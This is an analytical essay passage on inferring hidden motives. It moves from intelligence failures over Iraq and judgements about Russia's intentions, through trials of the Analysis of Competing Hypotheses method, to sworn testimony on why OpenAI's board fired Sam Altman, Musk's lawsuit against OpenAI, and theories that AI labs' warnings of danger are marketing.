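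Claims about motives would mostly fall under what Mandel and Barnes call explanatory judgements, such as those about an event's probable cause. About 980 of the 3,881 judgements in the first study's reports were of this kind, and nobody scored them. So the best available record shows that professional analysts can forecast what governments will do, but it doesn't test whether they know the motives behind those actions.

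### Why Iraq seemed to be hiding weapons

Intelligence analysts famously misread the Iraqi government's motives. After losing the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear programme and its long-range missiles, and let United Nations inspectors check. It declared some weapons, secretly destroyed many others that summer, and kept few records of the destruction. Until 1995 it denied ever having made biological weapons. It repeatedly obstructed the inspectors until they left in 1998.

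The best explanation for Iraq's behaviour seemed to be that it still had weapons to hide. Sanctions had cost it something like $100 billion in oil revenue, and if it had nothing to hide, it could apparently have ended them by letting the inspectors look wherever they liked. The explanation also fit Iraq's record. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and inspectors had discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that its nuclear programme was much further along than Western agencies had believed.

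In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of the newer evidence was poor. An informant code-named Curveball had invented a story about mobile biological laboratories. Iraq had bought aluminium tubes that the CIA thought were for enriching uranium, although specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought they were for artillery rockets. Such evidence was easier to believe because it fitted what analysts already expected.

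After the 2003 invasion, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Its final report, by Charles Duelfer, concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted the sanctions lifted and had hoped to restart some of his weapons programmes afterwards. But he had also wanted Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years, to keep believing that he might have such weapons. He told FBI interrogators that he had feared Iran discovering Iraq's weakness more than he feared the American reaction. Inspectors who could go anywhere might also have learned how to find him.

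Some behaviour that looked like concealment was an attempt to comply. In 2002 Iraqi officials ordered units to clear out any leftovers of the old programmes before the inspectors returned. American analysts intercepted some of these orders and took them as evidence that Iraq was moving weapons.

Researchers still disagree about Saddam's motives, even though they have his files, recordings of his meetings and his own testimony. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2020 that he had not been deliberately keeping Iran unsure whether he had banned weapons. In her account, Iraq's leaders feared punishment if they admitted the full extent of their past cheating, and frightened or confused subordinates kept obstructing inspectors even when ordered to cooperate. If she is right, some of the obstruction had no single motive.

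### What the inquiries and Robert Jervis concluded

The US Senate's intelligence committee reported in 2004 that the underlying evidence did not support most of the agencies' main judgements about Iraq's weapons, and partly blamed groupthink. In Britain, Lord Butler's review suspected that analysts were overreacting to having underestimated Iraq before 1991. A US presidential commission found in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons, because analysts were "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions". The analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons. The commission found no sign that politicians had made analysts change their conclusions.

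The political scientist Robert Jervis disagreed with much of this in his 2010 book *Why Intelligence Fails*. He thought the inquiries had assumed that the reasoning must have been bad because the conclusion was false. He argued that the evidence available in 2002 made it plausible that Iraq had banned weapons, and more plausible than any alternative. In his view, the analysts should have been much less certain, and should have admitted how far they were relying on Saddam's past behaviour instead of new reports. But he thought better work would have lowered their confidence without changing their answer. The true explanation would have sounded far-fetched if anyone had proposed it, so the analysts were close to choosing from a "bad lot", a set of explanations that doesn't include the true one.

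Bayes' rule shows how Jervis could be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst who ignored the obstruction would have thought Iraq 80 per cent likely to have weapons, and that Iraq was 90 per cent likely to obstruct inspectors if it had weapons and 30 per cent likely if it didn't. The obstruction then raises the probability of weapons to 92 per cent. Now suppose the analyst learns that Saddam had other strong reasons to obstruct, which made him 80 per cent likely to do so even without weapons. The probability falls only to 82 per cent. Understanding his motives would have made the obstruction very weak evidence, but the analyst would still have thought Iraq probably had weapons.

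That result depends heavily on the 80 per cent prior. Someone who started from the Middle Eastern base rate of 17 per cent, which was too low for Iraq, would have reached 38 per cent on the first assumption about obstruction and 19 per cent on the second.

There is some evidence against Jervis's view that the mistake was so hard to avoid. Alan Barnes, who worked on the Canadian government's assessment staff and later studied its forecasts with Mandel, wrote in 2020 that the staff's reports in 2002 and 2003 were sceptical that Iraq had rebuilt its programmes. Barnes was describing his own office, so he is not a neutral source. Still, Canada's analysts knew about the same history of obstruction, and they seem to have asked for more evidence before drawing a conclusion from it.

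Jervis found a worse error in the CIA's work on Iran in 1978, the year before revolution overthrew the Shah. Analysts believed that the Shah would use force if the protests became a serious threat. He held back, so they concluded that the protests weren't serious. As long as they reasoned this way, only the Shah's collapse could show them that they had misjudged him. Inspections could at least have disproved the inference about Iraq. In 2003 inspectors visited suspected sites and found almost nothing, but by then many officials took the empty sites as proof that Iraq was good at hiding things.

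### Reading Putin correctly

Analysts sometimes judge a government's intentions correctly even when the government denies them. In late 2021 Russia massed troops near Ukraine and said it had no plan to invade. American and British agencies concluded that President Putin was preparing a full-scale invasion, and in December US officials described a plan involving up to 175,000 troops. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

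Other governments saw the same troops and disagreed. General Thierry Burkhard, then the head of France's armed forces, told *Le Monde* afterwards that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous" cost and that Russia had other options. France was right about the cost, but its analysts seem to have asked what a sensible leader would want, and Putin had badly misjudged the war.

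Russia's massed troops were consistent with both a bluff and a planned invasion, so analysts could not tell from the troops alone which one Russia intended. The Americans had better evidence, reportedly including intelligence on Russia's war plans. US officials also said in January that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the border. An army needs blood if it expects casualties, but has little use for it if it is only making threats. If Russia was, say, 80 per cent likely to move blood before an invasion and 10 per cent likely to do so during a bluff, someone who had thought the two equally likely should then have put the chance of an invasion at about 89 per cent.

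The same agencies then misjudged how the invasion would go. Many American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days, but it held. They had worked out what Putin wanted, but their forecast was wrong because they overestimated his army. A single case picked out afterwards, whether this success or the failure over Iraq, also can't show how often analysts are right.

### Which signals leaders and agencies notice

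The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used government archives to find out what evidence people rely on when they judge an adversary's intentions. Her 2014 book *Knowing the Adversary* covers British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies.

Theories of signalling imply that observers should focus most on actions that are hard to fake, such as withdrawing troops or accepting a treaty that limits one's own weapons. Yarhi-Milo found that they often didn't, a pattern she calls selective attention. Leaders relied on vivid events and their impressions of people they had met, and most readily noticed what fitted their existing beliefs. Intelligence agencies relied mainly on counts of weapons and forces, which they had the staff and equipment to collect.

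Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and came away thinking he could trust Hitler's word. Carter said the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 had changed his view of Soviet goals more than anything else in his presidency, though his adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski had been drawing pessimistic conclusions from Soviet activity in Africa for nearly two years. Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev over several summits, while US agencies that were still counting Soviet missiles were slower to accept that Soviet aims had changed.

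Chamberlain's personal impression badly misled him, whereas Reagan's was closer to the truth than his agencies' missile counts. Because Yarhi-Milo studied only three historical episodes, her work is much stronger evidence of which signals people use than of which signals are reliable. Her finding should still worry anyone who follows AI labs, because reporters who interview chief executives rely on the same kind of evidence as Chamberlain, and researchers who count a lab's chips rely on the same kind as the agencies. A lab with many chips could be planning to race ahead or to sell computing power to others.

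### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed a method to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that fits. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his manual for analysts, he called it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". After the September 11 attacks and the Iraqi failure, a 2004 law made American agencies use structured techniques of this kind, and Britain brought in similar reforms. The method, usually called ACH, has eight steps:

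1. List the hypotheses. Ideally they exclude one another and cover every possibility.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Work along each row, rating how consistent the evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that fits all the hypotheses about equally well.
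5. Add up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is the most likely.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong or deceptive.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the losers.
8. Say what future events would change the conclusion.

Step 4 could have helped with Iraq. If analysts had listed the hypothesis that Saddam had no weapons but wanted Iran to think he did, the obstruction would have fitted both explanations, and they would have crossed it off as evidence. But the method only helps if the right hypothesis is in the table, and Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) note in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* that it is unclear how analysts should choose the hypotheses.

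Step 5 is odder, because it discards all the evidence in a hypothesis's favour. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example in which hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B has ratings of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. Counting only the negative ratings, B wins by −1 to −2, although it explains almost nothing. If each of the first four items were twice as probable under A as under B, and the last a quarter as probable, Bayes' rule with equal priors would make A four times as likely as B.

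Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but hardly any single fact could refute a claim such as "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon". The rule also favors theories that rule nothing out. For example, no evidence is inconsistent with the theory that officials are hiding everything, so no rival theory can do better under the rule.

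ACH also has no step for priors. In the postponed launch example, an analyst might rate the lab's silence 1 for a safety problem, −1 for an engineering delay and 2 for a secret request. Only the engineering delay has a negative rating, so it ranks last under ACH, although it is the most probable explanation at 0.41.

### Trials of the method

Dhami and colleagues tested the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. A randomly chosen half took a half-day course in ACH and then used it on a problem. The other half worked on the problem however they liked and took the course afterwards. The problem was about a man from one of four fictional tribes. The analysts knew what share of the population each tribe made up, and had 12 clues about the man, such as the language he spoke, with the percentage of each tribe that each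 clue described.

| Tribe | Share of population | Probability that he belongs to it |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

Dividing the last column by the one before it shows how well the clues fitted each tribe. They fitted the Acanda about as well as the Conda, but the Acanda were so rare that he probably wasn't one. As with the secret request, the analysts could only get the right answer by combining the fit with the base rate. The results were:

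| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all 12 clues | 92% | 68% |
| Considered how well clues separated the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |

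The trained analysts were more thorough but hardly more accurate, and neither group did much better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed step 5 and relied on the negative ratings alone. Another 19 added up the evidence on both sides, which is more sensible than the method the course taught.

Each group had about 25 people, so the difference of three percentage points is compatible with ACH making analysts anything from about 24 points worse to 29 points better. The task was also much tidier than real intelligence work. The researchers reply that real problems, with missing and deceptive evidence, are harder, and that they see no reason why ACH would help with those when it didn't help with this task.

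Mandel and colleagues asked the same 50 analysts to estimate the probability of each tribe. Those who hadn't used ACH were a little more accurate, and their probabilities were more consistent with one another. An earlier experiment on 24 people, by Paul Lehner and colleagues in 2008, found that ACH made novices less likely to favour evidence for their initial hypothesis. It did not help experienced analysts, who were less biased to begin with.

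Martha Whitesmith ran the trial closest to the Iraqi case, described in *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2020). In 2016 she gave people a disguised version of the intelligence on Saddam's biological and nuclear weapons, to test whether the form of ACH that the British government taught its analysts would make people less influenced by the order in which they read the evidence and less inclined to favour evidence for what they already believed. It had no statistically significant effect on either, though a trial of that size would miss a medium-sized effect more than half the time. The possibility that somebody was lying had the most influence on whether people thought a piece of information was credible.

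Mandel and colleagues found that a better way to improve the analysts' answers was to adjust each person's probabilities to obey the laws of probability, for example by making them add up to 100 per cent, and then combine the answers of several people. This cut the average error by 61 per cent. Combining works because different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Combining answers would have helped much less in 2002, when most Western agencies made the same mistake about Iraq.

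## Theories about AI labs tested against sworn testimony

After an army occupied Iraq, investigators could search the country, and they learned that the theory about its weapons was wrong. Nobody gets that kind of access to an AI lab. A lawsuit comes closest, because lawyers can demand private messages and question executives under oath. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, produced such records in 2025 and 2026. Some of them bear on why OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, which thousands of people had already tried to work out by explanatory fit.

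### The firing and the theories about it

On 17 November the board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement, reprinted in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, gave no examples. The four directors who had decided to fire him were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The next day Brad Lightcap, an executive who wasn't on the board, told staff in a memo that the reason was not malfeasance or anything to do with finances, business, safety or security. CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023) reported that the memo had leaked. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

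The most dramatic theory was that OpenAI had made a secret breakthrough. Reuters reported on 22 November that researchers had written to the board about a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which could solve some school mathematics problems and might be a step towards much more powerful AI. A breakthrough would explain why the directors acted so suddenly and gave no details, and why the chief scientist turned against Altman. Reuters's sources had described the letter as one of several grievances, but in the version that spread, the breakthrough had caused the firing.

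Other people thought the directors had fired Altman for developing AI too fast. Many on social media blamed effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI catastrophes and to which Toner and McCauley had ties. This theory explained why directors would risk destroying a company worth tens of billions of dollars, since OpenAI's nonprofit board had a duty to humanity, not to investors. It also fit Sutskever's role as joint leader of a team that worked on controlling superhuman AI, but it contradicted Lightcap's memo.

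The theory that money was behind the firing also contradicted the memo. Reporters wrote that weekend that Altman had been trying to raise billions of dollars in the Middle East for a chip company, and companies often use phrases like "not consistently candid" when an executive has hidden a deal. Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, even had a market on whether prosecutors would charge Altman with a crime by the end of the month, though traders put the chance at 1 per cent.

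A few days later, the New York Times reported that Altman had tried to push Toner off the board. In October she had published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with its rival Anthropic's. This explanation fitted the board's wording best, since a chief executive who schemes against a director makes it harder for the board to do its job. It didn't explain why Sutskever had joined in firing Altman.

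### Betting on a motive

Scott Alexander's blog post *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) describes how traders judged these theories on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. By 4 December, they had put 1.7 million units of play money into a market on why the board had fired Altman. Apart from "we won't know", the five leading answers were all versions of roughly the same explanation, that the board thought Altman had been manipulating it to get rid of Toner. Traders in a second market, with a different design, reached the same conclusion. Traders thought that Q* existed, but that it wasn't a breakthrough and had played no part in the firing.

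Alexander's main point was that "why" questions are hard to turn into markets. In the larger market, anyone could add an answer, so people added near-duplicates such as "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative", which split the probability between them. The creator then promised to pay out on every true answer, which favoured vague answers because they are more likely to be true. Someone entered the board's own phrase about candour, and the creator struck it out.

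The second market offered a fixed list of mutually exclusive answers, which made the prices easy to read. The creator could also split the payout, for example 90 per cent to one answer and 10 per cent to another. But if the real reason is something nobody thought of, the listed reasons are a bad lot, and a high price for "Other" doesn't identify the real one.

A further difficulty is that the market's creator decides who won, so traders are predicting what the creator will come to believe. That depends on what the people involved choose to reveal. In another Manifold market, *Is the "Game of Thrones" theory of what happened at OpenAI*, traders bet on whether the outside directors had made a clever tactical move and got what they wanted. Eighteen traders put the chance at 26 per cent, and the market stays open until 2028. One commenter pointed out that the traders might not all be betting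 on the same story.

Markets on what would happen next were easier to score. On 20 November, Polymarket traders put Altman's chance of returning as chief executive by the end of the year at 10 per cent, and a day later they put it at 55 per cent, according to CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023). He returned, so the earlier price had a Brier score of 0.81 and the later one 0.20. Traders who blamed the firing on a plot against Toner could not be scored until there was better evidence of the directors' reasons.

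### What the participants said under oath

Toner's testimony came closest to a direct answer. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that in a video shown at the trial she said there was "no one single cause". The directors had discussed a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Their discussions had begun when Sutskever confided his concerns to her.

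She had said much the same in public two years earlier. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* quotes her as saying that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it. She said, for example, that he had not told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT, had not told it that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. She also said that after her paper came out, he lied to other directors to get her removed, but that by then the board was already seriously discussing whether to fire him.

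Sutskever testified under oath in a pre-trial deposition on 1 October 2025, and *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of his testimony. He had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, accusing Altman on its first page of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He thought the board should fire Altman. He sent the memo as a self-deleting email, and didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

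Sutskever also testified that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, and had been waiting until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. A series of departures from the board created that majority. So the timing, which had led people to look for a sudden cause such as a breakthrough or a quarrel, depended partly on who was on the board.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, briefly replaced Altman as chief executive. She testified that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he was at times deceptive (Bensinger and Babu, 2026). According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she said he had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board.

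### How the theories did

| Theory | Score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Secret breakthrough (Q*) | Unsupported | Toner and Sutskever gave other reasons, and Sutskever had considered the removal for at least a year |
| Safety dispute | Partly supported | Some complaints were about misleading people on safety checks, but the directors objected mainly to being misled |
| Money | Unsupported | Toner mentioned the start-up fund only as something Altman had not disclosed |
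| Plot against Toner | Partly supported | Toner called it another example of dishonesty, but the directors were already discussing the firing |
| The board's stated reason | Supported | Toner, Sutskever and Murati all described a lack of honesty |

The board's stated reason held up best against the testimony, although Manifold's largest market had excluded it. That exclusion was fair, because "he misled the board" leaves out what he misled it about. But the board had hidden the details more than the motive, and many people wrongly assumed that such a short statement must conceal a different reason.

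The Q* theory failed even though the project was real. Reuters reported in 2024 that OpenAI had renamed it Strawberry, and in September of that year the company released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which came out of this work. People who believed in Q* were right that OpenAI had something important it hadn't announced. But they wrongly assumed that an important secret must be the reason for an important decision.

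The Toner theory offered a motive for the three outside directors, but they couldn't have fired Altman without Sutskever. They held half of OpenAI's six board seats, and Altman and his ally Greg Brockman, the company's president, held two of the others. Sutskever testified that he had thought Toner's article close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and had at one point supported asking her to leave, so he clearly didn't turn on Altman to protect her.

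Traders had still done fairly well. They rejected Q* within two weeks of the Reuters story, and chose a theory that was at least part of the truth. They did worse on another rumour that Alexander discusses, apparently that the board had tried to merge OpenAI with Anthropic. He says traders seemed to think it hadn't happened. Sutskever testified that a merger had been proposed, though he didn't know by which side. The directors discussed it with Anthropic's leaders on the weekend after the firing, and he recalled Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

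Sutskever had wanted Altman out long before the merger talks, and he was very unhappy about the idea of merging. An outsider who didn't know this could easily conclude from the merger proposal that the firing was a takeover by a rival. In the deposition, a lawyer for OpenAI asked Sutskever about connections that could suggest the same thing. Toner had been associated with a funder called Open Philanthropy, as had Holden Karnofsky, and Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who runs Anthropic with her brother Dario. The takeover theory would be a lovely explanation, in Lipton's sense, because it connects the paper, the firing and the merger proposal.

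### How far to trust the witnesses

All of the main witnesses had interests of their own. Toner and McCauley lost their seats when Altman returned, so they have a reason to describe the firing as principled. Murati now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab. Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI, which had risen in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. These interests should have made him kinder to Altman, so his criticism of Altman is more credible than it would be from a competitor with nothing to lose. (He had founded a competitor too.)

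Sutskever had checked very little of what he told the board. He wrote in his memo that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap. He also didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo, the model in Murati's story about the safety board, had gone through that board's review. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, he replied that it "didn't occur" to him. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to some of them, but he didn't know whether they had.

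The truth of Murati's account matters a great deal for whether Altman was dishonest, but less for why the board fired him. If Sutskever believed the account, as he says he "fully" did, it motivated him whether or not it was true. Altman told the jury that he is honest and trustworthy. He could be right about that even if Toner is also right about why she voted to fire him.

People can also count the same evidence twice. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, so the memo and her testimony are not independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complaints like Murati's are three times as likely if Altman habitually misled colleagues as if he didn't. Someone who starts at even odds should end up 75 per cent sure that he did. Treating the memo as equally strong, independent evidence would wrongly raise this to 90 per cent.

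Musk's lawyer tried to test another hidden motive. Three days after the firing, Sutskever signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's return, and he says he did so to save the company. The lawyer asked whether he had been afraid of losing his shares. Sutskever said no, and his own lawyer stopped him from revealing what they were worth. Even the exact figure would not have settled his motive, because wanting to save his stake would have led him to sign just as wanting to save OpenAI would.

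News reports of testimony can also be wrong. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Murati recalled Musk had been "creating chaos" among the executives. Bensinger and Babu report that she said this about Altman, which must be right, since Murati joined OpenAI after Musk had left its board.

When asked whether relying on secondhand knowledge had been a mistake, Sutskever answered that such knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". Dellsén said much the same of the best available explanation.

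### Musk's suit and its two disputed motives

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, and the trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Each side accused the other of hiding its real motive. Musk said OpenAI's leaders had set up a for-profit business to enrich themselves. The leaders said AI research needed far more money than donors would give, and that Musk was suing to damage a competitor of his own company, xAI.

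The most striking evidence against OpenAI was Brockman's private journal from 2017, when the founders were discussing a "b-corp", a for-profit company committed to a public purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted the journal when she refused to end the case before trial. She ruled that it "could be read to suggest" that Brockman meant to deceive Musk about keeping the nonprofit, according to the passage printed in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026). Brockman had written that he could not claim to be committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

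OpenAI answered with longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit on terms that included more board seats for him. On OpenAI's reading, Brockman was explaining why they should not make a promise they might break, and they never made it. The same sentence therefore fits both a plan to deceive and a refusal to deceive. Another line in the entry supports Musk, since Brockman expected him to say, correctly, that they had not been honest in the end about still wanting a for-profit without him. In a third line, which helps OpenAI, Brockman wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

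Musk's side had also quoted selectively. His court filing quoted him as wanting OpenAI to remain an essentially philanthropic endeavour. But in Brockman's notes of the call, Musk asked how to move from a nonprofit to something philanthropic that was also "B-corp or C-corp" (a C-corp is an ordinary company). Musk had suggested a standard company alongside a nonprofit as early as November 2015, in an email that became a trial exhibit.

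The records support the need for money as a motive. In his notes, Brockman put the cost of the following year's work at up to $150 million, and OpenAI says the founders told Musk that they would eventually need $10 billion. The records also give some support to personal gain. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Brockman had asked himself in 2017 what would "take me to $1B", and that his stake was worth almost $30 billion by the time of the trial. Brockman could have wanted both to fund the project and to get rich from it, and the notes don't establish whether he would have made the same choice without the second motive.

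The evidence most clearly shows a fight over control, which a choice between "mission" and "money" leaves out. Musk wanted control of the new company and the other founders refused. "The true answer is that we want him out," Brockman wrote. Altman testified that when the founders asked Musk what would happen to his control after his death, he suggested that it might pass to his children. Someone who wants riches also has reason to keep out a controlling partner, so the fight doesn't show that the founders were selfless.

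Musk's reasons for suing are just as mixed. His early willingness to have a for-profit makes it less likely that he objected to profit as such. On 17 February 2023, he publicly complained that OpenAI had become a closed company out for maximum profit. The complaint would be good evidence of sincerity if he had started planning a rival much later. But eight days after it, Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director close to Musk, told a friend that she had to leave the board because his own AI effort had become well known. The timing therefore can't separate sincere concern from competition. In February 2025, a group led by Musk's company xAI offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit, which is consistent with wanting to rescue the charity or to compete with OpenAI.

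The court never decided between these accounts. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jurors therefore did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted improperly by hiring away its staff for a rival business. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). His defeat is evidence about when he knew of OpenAI's plans, not about whether he was right about its leaders' motives.

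A court also leaves out evidence that an outside observer would want. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers kept three relevant things from the jury:

- the findings of WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI's new board had hired to review the firing
- a Wall Street Journal article on the firing
- a former executive's posts about why he had left

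WilmerHale had concluded in 2024 that the firing came from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or finances, and this agrees fairly well with the testimony. The judge was concerned about fairness, because admitting the review would have meant a trial within the trial, and nobody who wrote the article was there to question. People trying to infer motives can still use such sources if they allow for who paid for them and who supplied the information.

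### Which theories ever get checked

The directors' reasons for firing Altman came out by chance, through a lawsuit Musk had brought over something else. Nobody sued the board over the firing, but Musk could afford to continue his suit, and a magistrate judge ruled that the firing was relevant to it. Without that suit, Sutskever's memo might still be secret.

American law also requires more than explanatory fit before a plaintiff can demand a company's private documents. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused telephone companies of agreeing not to compete. The companies had stayed out of one another's territories, as they would have under a secret agreement, but the Supreme Court threw the case out because each company might have done the same on its own, in its own interest. Similarly, the four labs that endorsed a slowdown within nine hours of one another might each have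 acted independently, though their endorsements, unlike the alleged agreement, were public.

Musk's xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets, on the theory that OpenAI had used former xAI employees who had come to work for it to get confidential information. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 because xAI had twice failed to plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used such information. There was no trial, so the public learned little about what OpenAI's recruiters had intended.

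The cases that reach trial are therefore an unrepresentative sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 suspicions about labs' hidden motives are true. If 10 per cent of the true ones and 2 per cent of the false ones reach trial, the courts will examine 20 true suspicions and 16 false ones. Someone who looks only at trials will conclude that 56 per cent of suspicions are true, when only 20 per cent are.

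Settlements have the opposite effect, because a company with damaging documents has the most to gain by paying to keep them private. If companies settled three-quarters of the true cases before trial, courts would examine five true suspicions and 16 false ones, and 24 per cent of suspicions would appear to be true. Nobody knows how large either effect is for AI labs, so trial records can't provide a base rate.

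### Are the labs' warnings marketing?

No court has tested one of the most common theories about AI labs, that they warn of danger to sell products or to get rules that suit them. The theory spread widely after May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *A Manifold Market "Leaked" the AI Extinction Statement* lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among those who signed.

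The theory has two versions. In the marketing version, a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising its power. In the regulation version, big labs exaggerate the danger so that governments will impose rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Two prominent AI researchers backed the regulation version in October 2023. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's AI research team, said that large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with freely available models. Yann LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture their regulators. His employer at the time, Meta, gave away its models and so had its own interest in the argument. In 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, made the same charge against Anthropic.

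The theory fits some facts well, such as Altman asking the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, when OpenAI was ahead of its rivals. It is also odd for a company to build something that its leaders say might kill everyone, and less odd if they don't mean it. Leaders who do mean it can reply that others will build it anyway, so careful people should get there first. That reply is convenient for the companies, but this doesn't make it false.

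Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, replied to Ng that his own departure from Google did not fit the theory, because he had left to speak freely about the danger. Many others who signed the statement were professors with no lab to promote. Their signatures show that sincere experts hold the view, but not that the chief executives do, and an executive could exploit a danger even if it is real.

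Amodei replied to Sacks by pointing out that Anthropic had supported a Californian safety law that exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. A lab that wanted to burden small competitors should have opposed the exemption. That is a good reply to the regulation version, but it does nothing to the marketing version, because supporting a law that applies to giants also makes a company look like one. To separate the explanations, an observer needs events that each of them makes more or less likely:

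| What to look at | If it is marketing | If it is about favourable rules | If it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages | Executives discuss how warnings affect sales | Executives discuss what rules will cost rivals | Executives express the same fears as in public |
| When warnings come | Near launches and fundraising | Near votes on new laws | After worrying test results |
| Rules that bind only the largest labs | Support if it brings good publicity | Opposition | Support, even at some cost |
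| Long, costly delays | Rare | Rare, unless rivals must also wait | Sometimes, even if rivals carry on |

The evidence so far is mixed. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a Californian bill that would have applied only to very expensive models. The regulation version predicts this, but a sincere company might also dislike a particular bill. The delays to GPT-6.1 Astra and to one of Anthropic's training runs are some evidence of sincerity, unless one dismisses every delay as a publicity stunt. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may also be evidence of it.

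Private messages would be the best evidence, and Musk's suit produced a few. In the September 2017 call, Sutskever described the mission as reducing existential risk by building friendly AI. ChatGPT was five years away, so he had no customers to impress. But Musk said in the same call that it was vital to "tell the story and not lose moral high ground", so the conversation supports both sincerity and public relations as motives. The notes also date from long before the labs had products to sell or laws to influence, so they may not reflect the labs' later motives, and OpenAI chose which extracts to publish while it was defending itself in court.

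## Inferring governments' motives on AI

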